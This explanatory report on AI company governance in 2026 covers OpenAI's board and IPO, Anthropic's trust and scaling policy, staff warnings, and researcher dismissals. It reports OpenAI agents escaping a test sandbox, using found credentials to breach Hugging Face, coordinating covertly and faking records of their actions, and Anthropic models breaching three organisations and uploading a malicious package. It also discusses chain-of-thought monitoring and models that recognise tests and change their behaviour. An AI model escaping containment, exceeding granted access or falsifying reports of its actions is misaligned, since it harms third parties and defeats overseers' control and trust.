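The suit shows that an attorney general was willing to act against OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the 2025 conditions work. California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that never agreed to such conditions. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is accurate, regular meetings with executives had not given his office the information it needed.

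Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely. He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he calls risky. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled as a violation. The monitoring and testing order would probably do the most for safety, because OpenAI could not simply pay and continue as before.

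### How a public offering would change the directors' position

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The offering would not by itself change the directors' duties, since the mission-only rule on safety is in the company's charter. But it would make lawsuits much easier. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over the balancing duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that.

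The offering would also give more influence to investors who care mainly about returns. New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove a director they considered too cautious. If the board halted a release and the share price fell, investors might claim that its real reasons had nothing to do with safety, and that the mission-only rule therefore did not protect it. The outcome would depend largely on how a court defined "safety and security", a phrase OpenAI has not publicly defined. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive the offering.

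Caution would also immediately reduce the Foundation's wealth. If halting a release cut the share price by 5%, a Foundation with $200bn in OpenAI shares would lose $10bn, ten times what it planned to spend in a year.

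## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and Jacob Coxon's resignation

The OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of OpenAI's business, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body it created in 2023 so that outsiders who own no Anthropic shares would eventually choose most of the company's directors. But before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders took new powers.

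### How the trust works

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as an answer to externalities, the costs a company imposes on the general public, who cannot bargain with it as customers and suppliers can. Being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's directors answerable to the public, because normally only shareholders can elect, dismiss or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a shareholder with votes but almost no financial stake.

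Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the trust's design, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They know the design well but are not neutral judges of it. The trust holds special Class T shares, which let its five trustees elect and remove certain directors. At first the trustees could choose one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

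Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. The original group included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. By July 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader, was the only original trustee left. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar; and Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee.

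None of these four is an AI safety researcher by profession. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees do not approve individual models, so technical expertise matters less for them than for OpenAI's safety committee. But they still have to judge whether the directors are handling a technical danger well.

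The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They can also request any information or resources they reasonably need, although Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. These rights are broad, but they help only if the trustees know what to ask about.

The trustees and shareholders can agree to change or end the arrangement. Until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, they could also do this with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can act without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic describes this override as a "failsafe" for an experimental structure.

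The 2023 announcement did not give the size of that supermajority. Critics objected that outsiders therefore could not tell whether a few big investors could abolish the trust if it got in their way. Under the trust agreement, the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the agreement, but the public cannot.

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority, ahead of the September 2027 deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, later wrote in an online discussion that the trust "kinda" elected a majority.

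### New powers for the founders

Anthropic filed its plans for a public share sale on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The qualifier "generally" concerns one of the seven seats, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

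| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | The other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of votes |
| One | The trust nominates a candidate, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. If the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, they could freely replace three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. If the director in the shared seat supported Amodei, the trustees would need the consent of the founders' committee to replace that person. The founders could not give the seat to anyone the trust had not nominated.

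Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. That is probably true while the trustees and founders agree. But the shared seat could decide the outcome of a serious dispute between them, which is when an independent trust would matter most.

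The founders' majority comes from a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The seven founders own it through a joint company, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them could decide if a simple majority is enough. The founders could sell most of their shares and keep 50.1% of the votes, whereas Mark Zuckerberg would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough shares. But no single founder controls Anthropic, and the founders together cannot choose most of its board.

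Employees also have a formal role through Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. By thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic's staff might therefore be able to help defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave.

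After Sam Altman's dismissal, worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports his answer as "what happened at OpenAI can't happen to us". That would reassure an investor afraid of suddenly losing the chief executive more than someone who wants to know whether anybody could remove Amodei if he became reckless.

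The best argument for the founders' powers is that they also protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive to rush, though not their interest in winning. Todd Underwood, a former Anthropic engineering leader, told The Irish Times that the company would choose safety over making money.

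In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. But this legal form only allows directors to refuse money and doesn't require them to, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same report that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

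There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or forcing Anthropic to give up a profitable plan, so their power remains untested. They may have influenced decisions privately, or the founders may have done nothing the trustees wished to stop.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic had also bound itself through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. For example, a model that could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon would require stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable before it had the required safeguards ready.

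This was a stronger promise than a general commitment to be careful, because Anthropic set the conditions before it knew what it would have to give up to keep them. But Anthropic also judged whether it had met them and could rewrite them. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model to which it applied level-three safeguards, it narrowed the level's security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some employees. The change may have been realistic, since stopping a trusted engineer from stealing a model is very difficult, but it made the requirement easier to meet just as it began to apply.

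Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer delay development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models.

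Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, defended the change by arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead. Fixed thresholds also give staff a strong reason to avoid interpreting an ambiguous test result in a way that would halt the business. A Risk Report lets staff describe a danger frankly without triggering a shutdown.

Both arguments have force, but Anthropic could have foreseen everything they depend on. Its founders had left one competitor to start another, so they knew in 2023 that rivals might not stop. The new condition also makes a pause unlikely when one would be most useful. If several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, and each can cite the others as its reason to continue. Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off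 an alarm.

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic's board to consult the trust before changing it. Nothing public shows what the trustees advised about version 3.0 or whether they objected. Directors chosen by the trust did not form a majority of the board until seven weeks later. Anthropic's October filing still ruled out slowing down alone, according to thezvi. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trust accepted the loss of Anthropic's best-known safety promise or failed to prevent it.

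### Three breaches during tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and that the incidents went back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

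Anthropic deserves some credit for candour. It named the models, gave the number of victims, and disclosed details that damaged its reputation for safety a few months before it sold shares. But it made the disclosure two weeks after Hugging Face reported an attack that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then had good reason to fear that someone else would reveal its failures, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty than it would have been before that attack made headlines.

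The breaches are better evidence about competence. A company that tests a model's ability to hack must expect it to try, so confining the test to practice targets is a basic precaution. Anthropic failed to do this more than once, and up to three months passed before the public knew. Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Either Anthropic had missed it in July or its models had broken into another system since then.

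The trust could not have prevented these breaches by electing different directors in an emergency. Directors can demand better testing procedures, but they depend on staff to notice when a test goes wrong.

### What Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his posts drew more than 125 million views.

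Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to develop powerful AI first. In the full posts, quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take, and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable may be necessary.

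Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. These statements are consistent, because a company can follow all its procedures and still take part in a race that Coxon thinks nobody should run. But they make his case very different from that of Frances Haugen, who left Facebook with thousands of pages of documents.

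| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Colleagues at Anthropic spoke of an "endgame" and "crunch time" for humanity | He heard them |
| Executives and senior researchers express more fear privately than in public | Private conversations, which outsiders cannot check |
| AI models often recognise tests and change their behaviour | His daily work |
| AI writes most of the companies' code, and people no longer check it carefully | His experience at work, extended to whole companies |
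| Competition will make companies skip safety steps | A prediction from their incentives |
| Humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI | His judgement |

Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues said and how they worked. His experience in pretraining helps him judge how quickly models are improving, but it gives him no special knowledge of whether AI will cause human extinction, which researchers disagree about widely. Some of his predictions are near-term enough to check. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

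The filing gives some support to his claim about self-improvement. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes using AI to develop better AI as central to its business plan, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. If that summary is fair, Coxon described his employer's strategy accurately, even if one disagrees with his conclusion.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff had to stay six months before any vested. His first shares would have vested around the beginning of November, shortly before the company's stock market launch. Their value is not public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing equity he had already earned. Each man's willingness to lose equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but not much evidence about whether he was right.

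NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still owns OpenAI shares. He could in principle profit if Anthropic's troubles helped OpenAI. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic and called for restrictions that would hurt both companies, so the shares do little to explain what he said.

### How Anthropic responded

Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, replied, "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, but said the risk from present models was low. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, highlights Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger added that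 he believed the company was trying its best.

Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, because he still worked there and had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing. It also suggests that staff could disagree with the company's public message without leaving. Google's and OpenAI's agreements, by contrast, had banned former staff from ever criticising them. But a worried employee can't stop a project just because the culture is open. If their own expert sees a risk above 10% and no plan to remove it, Anthropic's leaders need a very good reason to continue.

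Anthropic's reason is that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. The company also said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. The timing does not prove that Coxon prompted the essay, since Amodei may already have been writing it. There is no sign that Anthropic retaliated against Coxon.

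### The hearing in New York

On 5 October 2026, Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of fines. The hearing was the first to involve all 51 members since 2022, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council issued rare subpoenas to Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives, but Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, was not on their panel.

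Kokotajlo argued that companies are poor at noticing when a model has the wrong goals. He pointed out that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had received reasonable scores on alignment tests. This is stronger evidence than a general warning because the tests failed to predict how the agents would behave. However, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years before the attack, so he was relying on published accounts.

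Turner said that before Google signed its Pentagon contract, he sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy executives who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it. Google signed while they waited." If so, a researcher got a detailed proposal to the head of the laboratory and still had no effect on the decision. Turner also said that the contract had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", although press reports describe some weak ones.

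The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None of them gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press report carried by KSAT.

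Dwyer was right that nobody can calculate this risk precisely, and a false number would have been worse than none. But her answer does not justify OpenAI's decision to continue. If even a 1% risk is unacceptable, a company needs reason to believe the risk is lower before it trains a more powerful model. Dwyer said OpenAI should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people could control them, but she did not tell the council how strong the current case was.

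Menin also asked about Altman's remark to Politico, published the day before, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Kevin Dugan of The Wall Street Journal reports that Dwyer called some risks unacceptable but said it was important to put the technology into as many hands as possible. In this account, Dwyer did not say which risks OpenAI would accept on everyone else's behalf.

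Anthropic's representative, Logan Graham, told the council that mistakes with powerful AI have "real consequences" and welcomed "smart regulation". He gave no estimate of the risk either, although Hubinger had published one four weeks earlier. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and Coxon put the chance of losing control at more than half. These estimates describe different events and none comes from a reliable method, but the council could question them.

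## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he published his warning, but two OpenAI employees emailed theirs to the company's top executives months before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns, but it holds most of the evidence that could show whether this is true.

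### The warnings about testing

The two employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while it tested what they could do. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, executives answered that OpenAI had to test as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

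"Ignored" is therefore not quite the right word. If the report is accurate, executives answered the warning and put the release schedule first.

The Times saw the employees' messages, so their warnings are better established than most anonymous claims. But the article doesn't date the messages, name the executives, or make clear whether reporters saw the reply or only heard about it. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

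Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The emails therefore don't show what Altman knew.

Outside security researchers had similar trouble getting OpenAI to listen. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into its systems that could have let it read employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, a nonprofit called the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. OpenAI didn't respond until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. It then fixed the flaw, but researchers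 without friends at OpenAI can't rely on a reporting process that works this way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain the agents. The agents escaped to the internet, used login credentials they had found to enter Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded source code. They did much of this within 13 hours. About 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked records of their actions, and none alerted a human.

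OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models under test had reached the internet. In a letter to Altman, Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, writes that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let testing continue both times. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

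OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Lacking hindsight is a fair excuse for misreading one ambiguous alarm, but a weaker one when employees have already told executives that the monitoring is inadequate.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October OpenAI said it had run new monitoring software on records of the attack, and the software had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, because 30 hours would have been enough time to stop the test. But OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran this check, and detecting an unfamiliar attack is harder.

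### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on monitoring models and making them follow human intentions. Much of this work depends on the chain of thought, the interim steps that a reasoning model writes in ordinary language before it answers. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in late 2024. A person or another AI system can read the chain of thought and may find, for example, a plan to cheat on a test.

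In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Current models must put much of their reasoning into words to carry it from one step to the next. A new kind of design could instead have them pass along lists of numbers from their internal calculations. The numbers can hold more information than words, which might make the models more capable, but people can't read them. Written reasoning is an imperfect record, since a model can leave out what influenced it, but OpenAI's staff relied on it to find out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

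If opaque designs work better, a company that renounces them alone may fall behind one that adopts them, so critics want all the companies to agree to renounce them. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

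By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He also said he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

All three researchers had also voiced their fears in public. Wang signed a July letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for slower development. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The blogger thezvi quotes these posts in a commentary sympathetic to the researchers, but the posts also support OpenAI's case by showing that it tolerated blunt criticism from its staff for at least some time.

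### From the leak inquiry to the dismissals

After the attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine some of its records. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI nevertheless made him the technical contact for the investigation, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' records. Korbak messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

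On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats between the two of them. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time.

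About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. When the news broke that day, OpenAI did not name the three or say what information they had shared. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which takes its headline from Casar's reaction, quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

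The three replied a week later with a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of the article about Astra and said they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and top executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place in the company, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers continue talking to outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on these conversations so that colleagues would not have to guess what was allowed.

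OpenAI answered publicly on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. OpenAI agreed that the industry should keep advanced models monitorable, promised to continue working with outside assessors, and praised the three researchers for their "willingness to speak up". But it stood by the dismissals and said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it did not describe.

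### The two accounts compared

The three people OpenAI dismissed say they received no written explanation, so the only detailed accounts of its reasons come from them.

| | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the researcher reports | How he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | Repeatedly opening an executive's email |
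| What both sides accept | He worked with METR and used Signal | He was in contact with Greenblatt | She had access to the inbox |
| What they dispute | Whether he mishandled sensitive information | Whether he mishandled sensitive information | Whether she did anything worse than open one email by mistake |
| What neither side has published | The rules for his work with METR, and his messages | OpenAI's authorisation, and the proposal as he sent it | Records of what she opened, and her request to lose access |

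Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as one reason for dismissing them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a basic security precaution. Neither OpenAI nor Korbak can produce a deleted message to show whether it contained a secret.

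Greenblatt denies that he was the source of any confidential information in the article, and told the Journal that he never gives such information to reporters. His denial answers only part of the accusation, because an OpenAI researcher could have told him too much even if he passed none of it on. The Information could then have learned about Astra from somebody else. OpenAI's statement of 9 October did not accuse any of the three of being the newspaper's source.

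Wang's case has less to do with outsiders. She said she had once needed the executive's inbox for her work, and had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the company immediately and did not share the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access, which makes the stated reason harder to understand. OpenAI may object to what Wang read or how often she looked, but it has not said so. In its statement defending the dismissals, OpenAI also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which would include Wang's if her account is complete.

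OpenAI had serious secrets to protect. Even Anthropic, which has given METR unusually broad access, withholds the design of its models. The Free Press Journal notes that the authorities had arrested a Saudi national weeks earlier, accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings. An employee who discusses model designs with an outsider on an unapproved app, and lets the messages delete themselves, gives an employer reasonable grounds for suspicion.

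But suspicion does not prove that anyone disclosed a secret, and OpenAI has not specified in its later statements what any of the three researchers did. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These descriptions are consistent with each other.

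OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a former employee's messages, but it hardly justifies keeping the explanation from the employee. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to send its concerns to the three of them in writing. Legal caution is a more likely reason, since a written explanation could become evidence against the company. OpenAI may also have in mind the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024. He says OpenAI told him plainly which document led to his dismissal, and he then publicly described it as harmless.

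### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI had dismissed another critic, Ryan Beiermeister, nine months earlier. She led the team that writes the rules for using its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and told colleagues that it could harm users, that OpenAI could not adequately keep the material away from teenagers, and that its measures against child exploitation content were too weak.

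OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence and before the planned launch, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, also reprinted from the Journal.

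Several other employees had expressed similar concerns, as had members of a council that advises OpenAI on users' well-being. In March OpenAI abandoned the product. InsideHook's *OpenAI Won't Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot* attributes the decision partly to employees' reluctance to build it and investors' worries about the consequences. The cancellation does not establish why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, because she could have been right about the product and still have mistreated a colleague.

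OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Beiermeister was separate from her objections, at least on its face. An investigator could ask what she had done to the colleague without deciding whether adult mode was a good idea. In Korbak's case, the two are almost impossible to separate, because the conversations OpenAI held against him were part of the safety work it had assigned him. He wrote on X that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

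### How to tell retaliation from discipline

Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on the employer's motive, and a dismissal can have more than one. Many employees have broken some rule about messages, documents or passwords, so a company that wants to get rid of a critic can search until it finds a real violation. It may also find the same violation during an honest leak inquiry. Either way, the company can truthfully say that the employee broke a rule. The question, as in Aschenbrenner's case, is whether the company would have dismissed the employee if he had never criticised it.

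Written reasons would help to answer this if they date from before the dispute became public. If a memo from September said that Korbak had sent Greenblatt a particular technical detail, METR or a court could check whether that detail was secret and whether he needed to share it. Written reasons also make it harder for a company to change its explanation later. The complaint against Beiermeister would help too, especially its date. If her colleague complained before she began to criticise adult mode, retaliation is less likely, although the company might still have treated the complaint more harshly because of her views.

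The timing of the October dismissals fits both explanations. OpenAI dismissed the researchers a month after the article about Astra, which is about how long a leak inquiry might take. The dismissals also came five weeks after METR published its embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack, and less than three weeks after Altman publicly promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI had known the researchers' opinions for months, which counts against the idea that it suddenly decided to punish them for what they believed. But it could still have lost patience with them over the METR report or their campaign against opaque designs.

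The most informative evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The security team also questioned other employees, some of whom may have used Signal with outsiders too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 employees had sent disappearing messages to people outside the company, and that 10 of them were prominent critics. If OpenAI chose three of the 40 to dismiss at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38, or about 1.2%. A chance that small would be a strong reason to suspect retaliation, but not proof of it, because the critics might also have had the most contact with the suspected leaker. The comparison would also mean very little if the other 37 had used Signal only for harmless messages, such as arranging lunch.

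The same test could also clear OpenAI. Its explanation would be much more convincing if it had previously dismissed quiet employees for similar conduct, or kept equally outspoken researchers who followed its rules. In Beiermeister's case, investigators could ask what happened to the other employees who opposed adult mode, and to managers who faced similar complaints but did not oppose it. OpenAI has the records needed to answer these questions, which the people it dismissed lack.

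Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may discourage others. Employees who hear only of a "breach of trust", and not which rule a colleague broke, have to avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations with auditors that the company officially welcomes. It is also unclear whether any statute protects what staff tell a private evaluator. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. He is an interested witness and the colleagues are anonymous, but their fear would be reasonable. thezvi argues that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, so clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups would be early evidence of its intentions.

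### The letters from Congress

Casar began questioning OpenAI about its security before the dismissals. On 10 August he and other members of Congress asked it to release the records of the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026)). OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to reports that it and others had already published.

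Two days later Casar called the reply "insufficient". He objected that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine how agents had used message boards since May. He also listed questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He set a deadline of 15 September.

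On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to outside safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

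The letter's signatories also noted that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' emails about testing. Casar's first letter had asked about the attack before the emails became public, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI tried to hide them. But a staff warning about poor monitoring was clearly relevant to how the attack happened.

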